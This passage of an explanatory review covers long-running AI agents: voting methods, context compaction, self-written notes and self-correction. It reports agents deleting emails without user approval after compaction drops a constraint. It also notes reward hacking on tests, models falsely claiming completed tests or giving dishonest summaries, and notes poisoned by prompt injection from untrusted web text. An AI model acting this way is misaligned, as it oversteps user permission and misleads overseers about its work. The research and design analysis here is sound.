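|---|---|---|---|---|
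| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, the model always failed the 255-move puzzle and nearly always solved the 288-move one. A constant error rate per step could not produce this result. The average error rate is a poor predictor of success here, because success depends on whether the puzzle contains a move that the model usually gets wrong.

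Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, gives the model a little more context. For each move, it collects several independent answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, it has the model write sequences of eight moves, starting from both the current position and the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made. It then counts the remaining sequences' answers for the disputed move as votes, again until one answer leads by three.

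This works because a move can be hard as the first move of an answer but easy later on. GPT-5.2 got the hardest move of the 15-checker puzzle right only half the time when its answer began there. It got that move right 74% of the time when it began one move earlier, and every time when it began two or three moves earlier. Its accuracy on the first move of the answers that began one move earlier was also 74%, which suggests that the sequences that started correctly went on to get the hard move right. If LEAD keeps only those sequences, about three quarters of all votes are correct, and requiring a lead of three votes raises accuracy to 96%.

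LEAD used 7.8 million tokens per attempt on the 15-checker puzzle, compared with 1.4 million for plain voting. It only looks further when the first answers disagree, so it accepts any mistake they all share. To make this rarer on the 17-checker puzzle, Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first answers to 70, which raised token use to 43.5 million. LEAD also never takes back an accepted move, so it prevents errors rather than recovering from them.

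The hard moves differ between models, so the puzzle alone doesn't make them hard. A vote among several different models might therefore prevent some errors on these moves at lower cost. Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining models but didn't test it.

### Do newer models change the findings?

The models in these experiments are now well behind the best, and the most recent was GPT-5.2. Self-conditioning is the finding most likely to be out of date, because thinking already removed it in the 2025 tests and today's leading models think. But thinking didn't remove the other departures from the simple model. Zhao's two models both used thinking and still did worse on steps that were part of a longer task. GPT-5.2 also still found certain moves hard, although it was thinking only at a low effort setting.

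Newer models can clearly work for longer. A half-life of 59 minutes means a failure rate of about 1.2% per minute of human work, and a half-life of 27 hours means about 0.04%. These figures give only a rough sense of scale, because the mathematical model is too crude, and the two sets of tasks too different, to take them literally. They also can't show whether newer models make fewer errors or repair more of them, since $e$ and $r$ affect the result in the same way.

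An agent with tools can also avoid most of the steps by writing code, which these experiments deliberately ruled out. Pushkin and Abbé note that models which fail such puzzles move by move can write a short program that solves them. The agent then takes a handful of steps instead of a million, and the computer does the rest without error. Good agents do this routinely, for example when they rename a function across a whole project with one command instead of editing 300 files. Writing code doesn't help with steps that need judgement, such as deciding whether a strange test result is a bug or a misunderstanding of the specification.

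## What happens when a run outgrows the context window?

MAKER could solve its puzzle without any history in the prompt, but an agent that works for hours on a real project needs some of its history, so the harness has to select which parts to leave out.

Many harnesses compact the context before the window is full. Claude models can take in a million tokens, but *Slipstream* (2026) reports that Anthropic recommends compacting at roughly 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks.

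### Why does trouble start before the window is full?

Models become less accurate as their context grows, well before it reaches the limit. Chroma's *Context Rot* found this in 18 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation, even on simple tasks. Later models still lose accuracy, but the best ones lose less. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models with inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 tokens and a million. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, possibly because its window holds only 200,000.

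Retrieval from long contexts can improve greatly from one model release to the next. In a test called MRCR, a long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to one of them. According to OpenAI figures quoted by CodingFleet, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both scored over 97% on conversations of up to 8,000 tokens, but between 512,000 and a million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 74.0%. Finding a passage is among the easier things to do with a long text, however. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 handled simple tasks well at around 128,000 tokens but did sharply worse as the tasks got harder.

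Length may not be the main reason accuracy drops in long contexts. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) kept the length fixed and changed the text around the relevant statement. With neutral filler, four of five small models answered 97–100% of questions correctly, though three of those four were tested only up to 4,000 tokens. When the filler consisted of statements in the same form as the relevant one, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Statements that competed directly with the relevant one, such as a second, different code for the same door, did the most harm. A single competing statement multiplied the loss by 9 to 110.

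If large models behave similarly, this is a problem for agents, because their working history contains many competing versions of the same information. It might include five versions of one file and a dozen test reports, with only the latest of each still accurate. Removing old material could then help even when the context window has plenty of room.

Larger windows have helped less than their size suggests. Epoch AI gives the limit as 1.05 million tokens for GPT-5.6 models and a million for Claude. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), agents answered questions by running a chemistry simulator. For 37 questions with long outputs, the harness kept up to either 100,000 or 500,000 tokens in the prompt. With the higher limit, accuracy went from 64.9% to 59.5% for GPT-5.4, from 56.8% to 51.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 35.1% to 43.2% for GPT-5.1. Each change amounts to two or three questions, so the higher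 limit made no clear difference to accuracy, but GPT-5.4 used more than twice as many tokens.

A model can do better on questions about a long document by reading only parts of it. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) compared giving models the whole text with letting them search the files using ordinary commands and read only the parts they selected. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.0 to 30.9 points higher with selective reading, depending on the benchmark and settings. Some of the gain may come from the commands themselves, since a search command doesn't overlook a matching line.

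### Dropping old text

The simplest remedy is truncation, in which the harness deletes the oldest messages until the rest fit. Truncation is predictable and takes little compute, but a message's age is a poor guide to its importance. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) point out in *Beyond Compaction* that truncation can remove the tool call that defined a variable the agent is still using.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured how a shortened history affects tasks such as tracking several account balances. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 when models had the full history, and by 0.50 when they had only recent messages and a carried-over state. The models were old and fairly weak (GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, for example), so these results are limited evidence about current ones. The effect also depends on the task, since a shortened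 history helped some models in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment.

A less drastic method deletes old tool results, such as file contents and search results, but keeps the agent's own messages. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the median call took in about four times as many new tokens as it wrote, so tool results probably make up most of a typical history. The agent can often recover them by opening the file again. Semenov and Dorofeev cite *The Complexity Trap*, a 2025 paper in which Lindenbauer and colleagues found this kind of deletion as efficient as having a model summarise the history.

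Some results can't be recovered by calling the tool again, though. Belcak and colleagues give the example of a tool that tosses a coin. If the agent later needs the outcome of the 40th toss, it can find it only if the harness has kept a complete, searchable log.

### Replacing the history with a summary

Compaction replaces the conversation with a summary that, in principle, keeps a little of everything. In Codex, the harness produces this summary by sending the model the whole conversation with a fixed instruction to summarise it. Most popular agents do something similar, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90–99% of the tokens, and that what the model keeps can vary from run to run.

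No summariser can be sure of keeping everything that matters. *KVMem* (2026) gives a short argument for this. Write $C(H)$ for the summary of a history $H$. Because summaries are much shorter than histories, some different histories must share a summary:

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \qquad H_1 \neq H_2$$

If a later step depends on a detail that differs between $H_1$ and $H_2$, the model can't tell from the summary which version is right. It therefore has to guess, when it writes the summary, which details the rest of the run will need.

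The timing of compaction also matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes two common rules, neither of which depends on what the agent is doing. If the harness compacts only at the context limit, the agent works for many steps with stale and mistaken text in its context. If the harness compacts at fixed intervals, it may do so halfway through a subtask and remove information the agent was about to use.

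### How a constraint disappears

Suppose a user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and adds, "don't act until I tell you to." The history initially contains this instruction word for word. At the first compaction, the model writes a summary $M_1$ of the history so far. At the second, it writes $M_2$ from $M_1$ and whatever has happened since. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains that $M_1$ is by then the only record of the first stretch of work. If $M_1$ omits the instruction, $M_2$ can't include it unless the user repeats it, and the agent has no sign that anything is missing.

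The instruction can also fade gradually. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) notes that a summary rewords the agent's situation, which can change what seems settled and how much caution seems necessary. "Don't act until I tell you to" might become "the user is reviewing the suggested deletions", and after another compaction, "next step: delete the suggested emails". Neither rewording looks like much of an error by itself.

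*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tried this inbox task with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and compacted the context at 100,000 tokens. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After a single compaction and a short message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The constraint survived in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

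Even when the user's next message restated the constraint, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions. So the sentence missing from the summary was probably not the only problem, and the rest of the summary may have made deletion look like the obvious next step. The percentages are rough because the 100 sessions came from only 20 random seeds, with five follow-up messages each.

More compactions should make the loss worse. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between users and agents and checked which of the users' constraints appeared in the next summary. About 81% did, but the losses were very uneven:

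| Type of constraint | Missing from the next summary | Would survive three compactions | Would survive five |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% | 83% | 73% |
| How to work | 35.9% | 26% | 11% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% | 25% | 10% |

The last two columns are a calculation that assumes the same rate of loss every time. The real decline is probably slower, since a constraint that makes it into one summary may be one that the model considers important. Still, the pattern is worrying, because it is easy to notice that a feature is missing and much harder to notice that an agent has stopped following a rule. (Forgotten rules don't explain why agents begin to cheat on tests, however. In the same study's experiments, reward hacking started before the first compaction.)

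### How much accuracy does compaction cost?

On benchmarks, surprisingly little. Belcak and colleagues compared full histories with compaction on six benchmarks, using contexts of at most 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5's scores changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 points, and those of GPT-5.6 Sol by between −3.3 and +4.4. On two of the benchmarks, they also tried an extreme version in which the model rewrote its summary after every single action and saw nothing else of its history:

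| Model and benchmark | Full history | Compaction, best setting | Compaction after every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2% | 52.8% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 88.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.6% | 88.8% | 84.3% |

Much of the 4.4-point gain in the middle column may be noise. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on SWE-bench Verified when the harness compacted at 36,000 tokens, but its median task with the full history never grew beyond 18,000 tokens, so more than half of the tasks probably involved no compaction. The gain also comes from the best of several settings, which could inflate it.

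The last column is better evidence because every task in it involved constant compaction. It suggests that short coding tasks need very little history. Most of the agent's progress is in the files it has edited, which it can reread.

Neither result contradicts the inbox experiment. Belcak and colleagues' harness put the original task back into the prompt word for word after every compaction, so the model couldn't lose the instructions. Users who add rules during a run don't get that protection unless the harness also preserves their messages.

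McFadyen and colleagues allowed budgets of tens of millions of tokens and compacted the context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. They found gains from larger budgets, but because every run in their main experiment used compaction, we can't tell from those gains how much compaction contributed or what it lost.

Their runs may also have involved fewer compactions than the budgets suggest. If a prompt starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 1,750 per step, an agent processes a total of about 4.7 million tokens before the prompt reaches 130,000. A budget of 10 million would then allow only about two compactions, and 30 million about six.

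Another of their results is indirect evidence that the three newest models could make good use of a long run despite compaction. On FrontierMath, those models solved more problems in one run of 10 million tokens than in ten separate runs of a million each, even though a problem counted as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The evidence is weak because there were only 12 problems.

### Can an agent mark what is safe to forget?

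Semenov and Dorofeev have the agent label its work as it goes, rather than having a model summarise it. The agent marks each stretch as exploration, such as reading code to learn how it works, or action, such as editing a file. For each action, it also names the explorations that the action relied on.

When the context exceeds a limit, usually 80,000 tokens, a simple program deletes material in a fixed order. It starts with the oldest finished action, because the results of that action are already in the files. It removes an exploration only after removing every action that depended on it. Within each action or exploration, it deletes bulky search results first, then smaller outputs, and removes the rest only if that isn't enough. It never deletes the user's messages. Because no model rewrites anything, the process can't introduce false statements.

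Nothing can depend on an action, so the program always removes every finished action before any exploration. Dependencies only protect explorations that an unfinished action is using, so in practice the rule is close to "delete old actions first, then old explorations".

The main test used GPT-5.4 and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The agent attempted all of them one after another in a single session, processing more than 80 million tokens for about $55. Over five such runs, it completed an average of 68.25% of the tasks, compared with 68.40% when each task had its own session. On three other benchmarks, the two setups also scored within three points of each other.

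This shows that a long session need not damage later work, which is useful for anyone who leaves an agent running. But it is poor evidence of coherence on one long task, because the 89 tasks are unrelated, as Semenov and Dorofeev acknowledge. An agent could forget everything after each task without doing worse, and the comparison runs, which did forget, scored the same. The tasks were also short, averaging about 900,000 tokens, or about a dozen calls with a context near 80,000 tokens.

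The experiment also doesn't show that labels are better than truncation, because Semenov and Dorofeev didn't test truncation. Deleting by age should work quite well when the oldest material belongs to finished, unrelated tasks.

The paper also includes a small case study with connected tasks. In the Linux kernel, the agent had to add a function that summarises information about a process, make its output available as a file, build the kernel and test everything in an emulator. With ordinary compaction, the summary after the first task described what the function did but left out the details needed to connect it to the file, so the agent had to explore the code again. The agent with labels still had those details. Both agents finished the first three tasks and had trouble with the emulator, where the one with labels got stuck in a loop until a person helped. Across this project and two easier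 ones, the runs with labels cost 23% less.

That is only an illustration, because there was just one run of each kind. Zeng and colleagues' projects would be a much better test, because every step builds on the agent's earlier code.

The method also has drawbacks. The agent has to label its work correctly, and if it forgets to name an exploration, the program may delete something the agent needs. With a limit of 50,000 tokens, accuracy held up, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent kept rereading code it had already examined. Frequent deletions also change the beginning of the prompt, so the provider can't reuse as much stored computation.

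### Handing work to sub-agents

Sub-agents keep clutter out of the main context from the start. In Context-Folding, a 2025 method that Semenov and Dorofeev describe, the model opens a separate context for a subtask and returns a short message when the subtask is done. The main history stays near 8,000 tokens while the agent processes over 100,000 in total. The main agent loses the evidence behind that message, so it may have no reason to look again if the message is wrong or incomplete.

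*COMPASS* (Wan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) uses separate contexts for oversight as well. The main agent searches the web and reasons about what it finds. A second agent, the "Meta-Thinker", watches for loops, misused tools and signs that the work is finished, and can interrupt. A third, the "Context Manager", then writes a new brief from its notes, the latest work and the Meta-Thinker's advice, and the main agent continues from that brief instead of its full history. The paper appeared at ACL, a major language technology conference, in July 2026.

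Wan and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard web searches (BrowseComp), general assistant tasks (GAIA) and Humanity's Last Exam:

| Setup | BrowseComp | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with search and browsing | 16.8% | 58.6% | 14.8% |
| The same, with a tool for reviewing its reasoning | 26.4% | 61.6% | 20.6% |
| The same, with a tool for managing context too | 29.8% | 63.1% | 28.4% |
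| A manager with sub-agents | 31.8% | 65.5% | 28.6% |
| COMPASS | 35.4% | 67.8% | 31.7% |

Most of the improvement came from giving a single agent the two extra tools. Adding sub-agents raised scores by only 0.2 to 2.4 points, and COMPASS added another 2.3 to 3.6. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, sub-agents made almost no difference. The tasks typically take 20 or more steps, which is short by current standards, and the models are now old. COMPASS makes more model calls, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation.

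### How are models trained to work across compactions?

For a long time, harnesses applied compaction to models that had not been trained for it. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows, compacting as often as the task requires. OpenAI saw it work on single tasks for more than 24 hours.

The model scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for its predecessor, and 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 52.8%. But the new model also used a higher reasoning setting, and OpenAI ran every test with compaction on, so the gains don't show how much the training for compaction helped.

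OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain the training method, but *CompactionRL* (2026) describes one. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. Each attempt consists of several stretches of work with summaries between them. If the attempt succeeds, the reward applies to the summaries as well as the actions, so the model learns to write summaries that help it finish. The trained models wrote more detailed summaries and did better on two coding benchmarks with the same maximum context. They didn't consistently improve on work that fit in a single window, which suggests that part of what they learned was specific to compaction.

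Summaries are hard to reward accurately because their effects may only show up many steps later, and CompactionRL can only approximate how much each summary contributed. Context-Folding adds more immediate signals by penalising the model during training when it lets the main context fill past half its limit without opening a separate one, strays from a subtask or makes a failed tool call.

Training hasn't made compaction harmless. As of August 2026, Codex still showed users a warning after compaction that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate. Rewarding finished work may also fail to fix the inbox problem. An agent that deletes the right emails without permission has completed the task, so a model will learn to preserve the instruction "don't act until I tell you to" only if training penalizes it for acting too soon.

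## Do the notes that models write for themselves help?

Notes clearly help an agent pick up a project in a new session, since without them it would have only the task and any files it had left behind. How much they improve the final result is less certain, because few published experiments run the same agent with and without notes.

The main advantage of notes over a summary is that no model rewrites them at each compaction. If an agent puts "don't act until I tell you to" in a file, the sentence stays there word for word until somebody edits the file. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for Claude's note-keeping feature, suggests that long runs use compaction to keep the context small and notes for information that has to survive it. But the agent still has to write the instruction down and read the file at the right time.

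### What do agents write down?

In the earlier example of an agent moving a shop's records to a new database, the task list might name forty tables, with a tick beside each one already moved. A progress log would cover what the last session did and what comes next. The agent should also record its decisions, such as storing prices in cents, and the reasons for them, so that a later session can tell whether those reasons still apply. It might also keep lessons from failures, for example that the import crashes on customers with no address.

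Programming agents usually also have Git, a version-control system that stores every saved change to the files with a short message. The agent writes the message and can get it wrong, but Git records the actual change. If a progress log lists a repair that never happened, the Git history will contain no such change.

Models write some notes by choice and others because the harness or the user requires them. Anthropic's memory tool involves both. Claude decides what to put in its folder of text files and how to organise them, but Anthropic's software automatically instructs Claude to look in the folder before doing anything else and to "ASSUME INTERRUPTION", since Claude may lose any progress it hasn't written down.

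An instruction can make almost any model keep a log, but it can't ensure that the log contains the right facts. In the introduction to *The components of agent memory*, Anthropic writes that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering "before it knows what's next". Summaries have the same problem. In a 2026 talk, Anthropic described moving from a single notes file, CLAUDE.md, to a folder that the model organises, and reported that Opus 4.7 was better at choosing what to keep.

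### Anthropic's design for projects with many sessions

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, relies mostly on notes that the harness requires the model to write. The main example is a request to build a copy of claude.ai, the company's chat website. In the first session, which uses a different prompt from all the others, the model only prepares for the work. It writes a startup script, a progress file and a list of more than 200 features, and makes the first Git commit (a saved set of changes).

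One entry in the list, for the New Chat button, has five steps for testing the button, such as clicking it and checking that the new conversation appears in the sidebar. Every entry also has a field that records whether the feature passes, initially set to "false".

Each later session reads the progress file and the Git log, works on one feature, tests it end to end and commits the result, according to Public Notes' *TL;DR*, a summary of the design. It also updates the progress file for the next session. Every part is a response to something that had gone wrong:

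| Part of the design | Failure it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| List of features, all marked as failing | Building everything at once, or declaring the project finished too early |
| One feature at a time | Running out of context halfway through a feature |
| Progress file and Git history | Guessing what earlier sessions did |
| Startup script | Wasting time on getting the application to run |
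| End-to-end test of each feature | Marking a feature as complete because the code exists |

Anthropic chose JSON, a strict data format, for the feature list because its models were less likely to overwrite it, according to AI Engineer (2026). Claude can still mark a feature as working when it isn't, because the checks are written descriptions that Claude carries out itself. It decides whether the feature works and changes "false" to "true".

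In its later harness, Anthropic gave that decision to a separate agent. A planner turned a one-sentence request for a tool for making video games into 16 features, spread over ten stages. Before each stage, the agent that wrote the code and the agent that tested it used shared files to agree on what would count as finished, and for one stage they listed 27 criteria.

When Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic removed the stages. Claude then worked coherently on a music program for over two hours, so it no longer needed the harness to divide the work for a build of a few hours. The testing agent now ran only after the building was done, and it still found serious gaps, including a record button that switched on and off without recording anything.

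For software projects that span several sessions, Anthropic's current documentation still recommends the old design, with a progress log, a feature checklist and work on one feature at a time. It also tells developers that Claude should mark a feature as complete only after an end-to-end check.

### Games with and without notes

The most direct evidence about notes that a model chose to write comes from Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting a series of enemies. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that access to a persistent folder of notes improved the model's performance three times more than it improved Opus 4.8's. Natural 20 reports that Fable 5 also reached the final act three times more often.

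This suggests that newer models get more out of their own notes. But we can't tell from the ratio alone how large the benefit was, since gains of three points and one point would give the same ratio as gains of thirty and ten. We also can't tell whether Fable 5 wrote better notes or used them better. Giving each model the other's notes would be one way to find out.

*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) controlled what the model saw much more tightly. It used the sequel, Slay the Spire 2, and a harness that builds a new prompt for every decision instead of adding to a growing history. The prompt can include the rules for the relevant cards and enemies, summaries of earlier games, and strategic guides that the harness inserts when the situation matches their conditions. The harness can leave out any of these without changing the rest.

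A typical game takes about 80 minutes and 67 calls to a model for strategic decisions. Cheng and colleagues kept the notes fixed and played ten games in each condition at the lowest difficulty:

| Notes in the prompt | Games won |
|---|---|
| No stored guides or summaries | 3 of 10 |
| Guides written by people | 6 of 10 |
| Guides made by filling in templates | 6 of 10 |
| Guides and summaries of earlier games | 6 of 10 |

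The number of wins doubled, but ten games are far too few to show that the guides helped. If the guides made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37% of the time. Reliably detecting a true rise in the win rate from 30% to 60% would take 40 to 50 games per condition.

The result is also only partly about self-written notes, because people wrote one set of guides. The guides from templates did equally well, which is mildly encouraging. Adding summaries of earlier games brought no further wins, although ten games were too few to reveal a small benefit. A plausible reason is that positions that look alike can call for different play, because the cards, items and route differ. In such a game, advice like "heal before the second boss" carries over to the next attempt better than a record of one fight. Cheng and colleagues had the same worry about raw logs, so their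 harness never searches them for similar positions.

### Notes in programming

Comparable tests in programming are scarce and weak. TheNote's *I Gave Claude Code a Brain* describes one developer's test on real repository tasks. Claude Code succeeded 58.3% of the time with a memory system that fetched only relevant notes, 50.0% with no notes, and 36.1% with a fixed CLAUDE.md file. These percentages would match 21, 18 and 13 successes in 36 attempts each, so chance could explain much of the difference. Still, the low score for the fixed file suggests that notes can make an agent worse if it has to read all of them every time.

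In the ProgramBench experiments, Program-Agent's notes on a program's behaviour were evidently good enough for another session to work from, but nearly all of the gain came from later comparisons with the original program.

Companies that use notes in their own products report much larger benefits. In its talk, Anthropic cited a customer whose internal knowledge agents made 90% fewer first-pass mistakes with memory. Anthropic is a vendor repeating a customer's figure, and it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the notes.

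### A summary with an index

Compaction permanently loses details, and a complete log is too long to reread. *Memex(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, Memex, that writes a short summary of its work and moves the full text into an archive outside the context window. The summary includes an index with a label and brief description for each archived block. When the agent needs a detail, it requests the block by its label, and the harness puts the original text back into the context.

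In one example, the agent is investigating a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. Six steps of searching and reading code have filled about 5,400 tokens. Memex replaces them with about 300 tokens, which contain the plan for the next steps and six labels for items such as a folder listing, two passages of code and a script that reproduces the bug. To archive a passage without copying it out, the agent quotes three short phrases from its start, middle and end, and the harness stores the whole passage verbatim.

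Wang and colleagues prove that this can work as well as keeping the full history, under one condition: the summary must always point to a small number of blocks, at most $B$, that together with the summary contain everything relevant to the next decision. If the summary has at most $s$ tokens and each block at most $L$, the agent never needs more than

$$s + BL$$

tokens of working context, however long the run gets. The condition is demanding, though. If a label is missing or its description is misleading, the fact is still in the archive but the agent has no way of knowing that it should look there.

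Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a fairly small open model, to write and use such an index. They trained it on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The model earned a reward for completing a chore and lost some of it for letting its working context grow beyond 8,000 tokens, repeating tool calls needlessly or formatting them incorrectly.

| | Before training | After training |
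|---|---|---|
| Chores completed | 24.2% | 85.6% |
| Largest working context | 16,934 tokens | 9,634 tokens |
| Times the agent compressed its context, per chore | About 6.5 | About 3 |
| Archived blocks it read, per chore | About 1 | 6 to 7 |

The rise from 24.2% to 85.6% is the effect of training rather than of having notes, because the agent had the archive both before and after. Some of the rise probably came from the model getting better at the game itself. Training the same model without an archive would show how much, but this comparison is only between the trained and untrained versions.

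Wang and colleagues also changed the game so that the agent would need its archive. The harness cuts off every summary at 300 tokens and no longer lists the valid actions, and the agent can look around the room only once. Once the location names have left the context, the agent has to get them from the archive. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can learn to use an archive, but it can't show how often ordinary tasks depend on details that a good summary would lose.

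The last two rows are more informative. The untrained model compressed its context often but rarely read what it had stored. Training made it write less often and read far more, so giving a model a place to store notes may not help much on its own.

### How do notes go wrong?

A false tick on a task list is especially harmful because later sessions may then ignore that part of the project. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a case where Claude claimed to have tested its work end to end when it hadn't. According to Digital Applied (2026), the same document reports that Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary of its code in 4.6% of cases in one test, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. When Opus 5.5 reported success without reservation in Multi-step SWE, it was wrong 26% of the time, although those steps were much larger than a typical checklist item.

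These rates are for summaries and final reports, and the rate for ticks in a progress file may be quite different. But even a low rate is a problem in a long list. If 2% of ticks were false, a list of 200 features marked as finished would contain four false ticks on average, and the chance of having none would be under 2%.

Other notes are true when the agent writes them and become false later. Suppose an agent writes a note to ignore the payment tests because they always fail. Once somebody repairs the tests, the note will make every later session overlook real faults. Course slides from UT Austin therefore advise developers to delete obsolete notes and to ask the agent to remove stale rules. Anthropic recommends regularly deleting files that nobody has opened for a long time. That reduces clutter but wouldn't remove the note about the payment tests, because every session reads it.

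A note can also be wrong when the model first writes it. Starting a session with an empty context should prevent self-conditioning, since the model no longer sees its earlier errors. But if the notes contain a wrong conclusion, the model starts the new session with that error and without the evidence that might have exposed it. Anthropic told its planner to avoid detailed technical instructions for a similar reason, since a mistake in the plan would spread to everything built from it.

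Cheng and colleagues take a more direct approach by testing a lesson before saving it. When the agent loses more health than usual against an enemy, their system proposes a new guide and tests it in three repeated trials. The guide has to pass at least two and do no harm in any. The system then compares it with existing guides and rejects or merges most candidates. This is practical in a game because the system can try the same kind of situation again. An agent halfway through a database migration usually can't repeat the earlier steps to check whether its lesson was right.

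Wrong notes may also come from an attacker. *Claude Managed Agents*, a guide to Anthropic's hosted agents, warns that a web page or other untrusted text could trick an agent into saving malicious instructions, which it would trust as its own notes in later sessions. The guide advises developers to make a store of notes read-only unless the agent needs to change it.

Reading long notes fills the context window, which is the problem notes were meant to solve. The memory tool shows at most 16,000 characters of a file at once, or roughly 4,000 tokens, and the agent has to request the rest. Claude Managed Agents limits each file to 100 kB, about 25,000 tokens, and its guide recommends many small files, each on one topic. Small files let the agent read less, but it has to recognise from the file names which ones it needs.

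Agents don't always check their notes. In another case from the system card, Claude risked disrupting a meeting without checking its memory, which contained a solution. The instruction to view the folder first mostly helps at the beginning of a session, but the agent may need a particular note hours later. Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by having the harness insert the relevant guide, which requires someone to specify in advance when each guide is relevant. When nobody can specify this, Memex's training is the most promising remedy.

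An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from a gap in its notes. In a developer's account on SpaceMolt, a trading ledger went missing and Claude, which had no record of it, denied it had ever existed. The developer responded with a rule, now in Claude's memory, that Claude should treat missing data as a bug, admit when it lacks context and offer to read the logs. Another file lists times Claude described what code did without reading it.

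In May 2026, Anthropic introduced "dreaming", a process that maintains notes between sessions. It reads an existing set of notes and up to 100 past sessions, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. It then writes a new set without duplicates or outdated entries, leaving the original intact. It also looks for patterns that a single agent can't see, such as recurring mistakes. Developers can let it update the notes automatically or review the changes first, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026).

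Dreaming should be good at finding notes that later sessions contradicted. It is less likely to catch a false belief that discouraged every later session from trying the alternative, because the records then contain no evidence against it.

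## Can models find and repair their own mistakes?

Models can often repair a mistake that produces a visible failure, such as an error message or a failed test. They are much less reliable when they have only their own judgement to rely on. Measured recovery rates in agent runs range from under 20% to nearly 90%, depending on the model and on what counts as an error.

### From Reflexion to reasoning models

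In 2023, Reflexion raised agents' scores considerably by having them write feedback on their failed attempts. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that such gains relied on outside help. The harness compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched, so the model never had a chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one. They tried the procedure with and without the answer key, allowing up to two rounds of review:

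| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed with the answer key | Reviewed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school maths problems (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, the 100 questions used for Reflexion (HotpotQA) | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice questions (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |

An answer key can also make guessing look like self-correction. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a program that picked a new option at random whenever the key rejected one would fix half of the wrong answers in two tries. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, nearly the score it reached by reflecting on its mistakes.

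Later experiments without feedback had more mixed results. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models revise their own answers. Accuracy fell in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, but some models gained more than 25 points.

Accurate models have the most to lose from a review. If a model gets a share $a$ of answers right the first time, repairs a share $R$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $H$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

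$$(1-a)R - aH$$

A model with 95% accuracy has 19 right answers for every wrong one. Reviewing its answers therefore raises accuracy only if $R$, the fraction of wrong answers it corrects, is more than 19 times $H$, the fraction of right answers it changes to wrong ones.

For example, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which was trained to reason at length before answering, corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers on GSM8K and spoiled only 31 of its 1,220 right ones, but that still left it four answers worse off. Nearly half of its reasoning hit a token limit, so unfinished work may explain some of the changes. On a harder test about cause and effect, where only 64% of its first answers were right, it corrected 213 answers and spoiled 49.

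Reasoning models also correct themselves before they give an answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, 14 models without reasoning training reached the right result 64.5% less often when the error was in their own text. Reasoning models had little or no gap.

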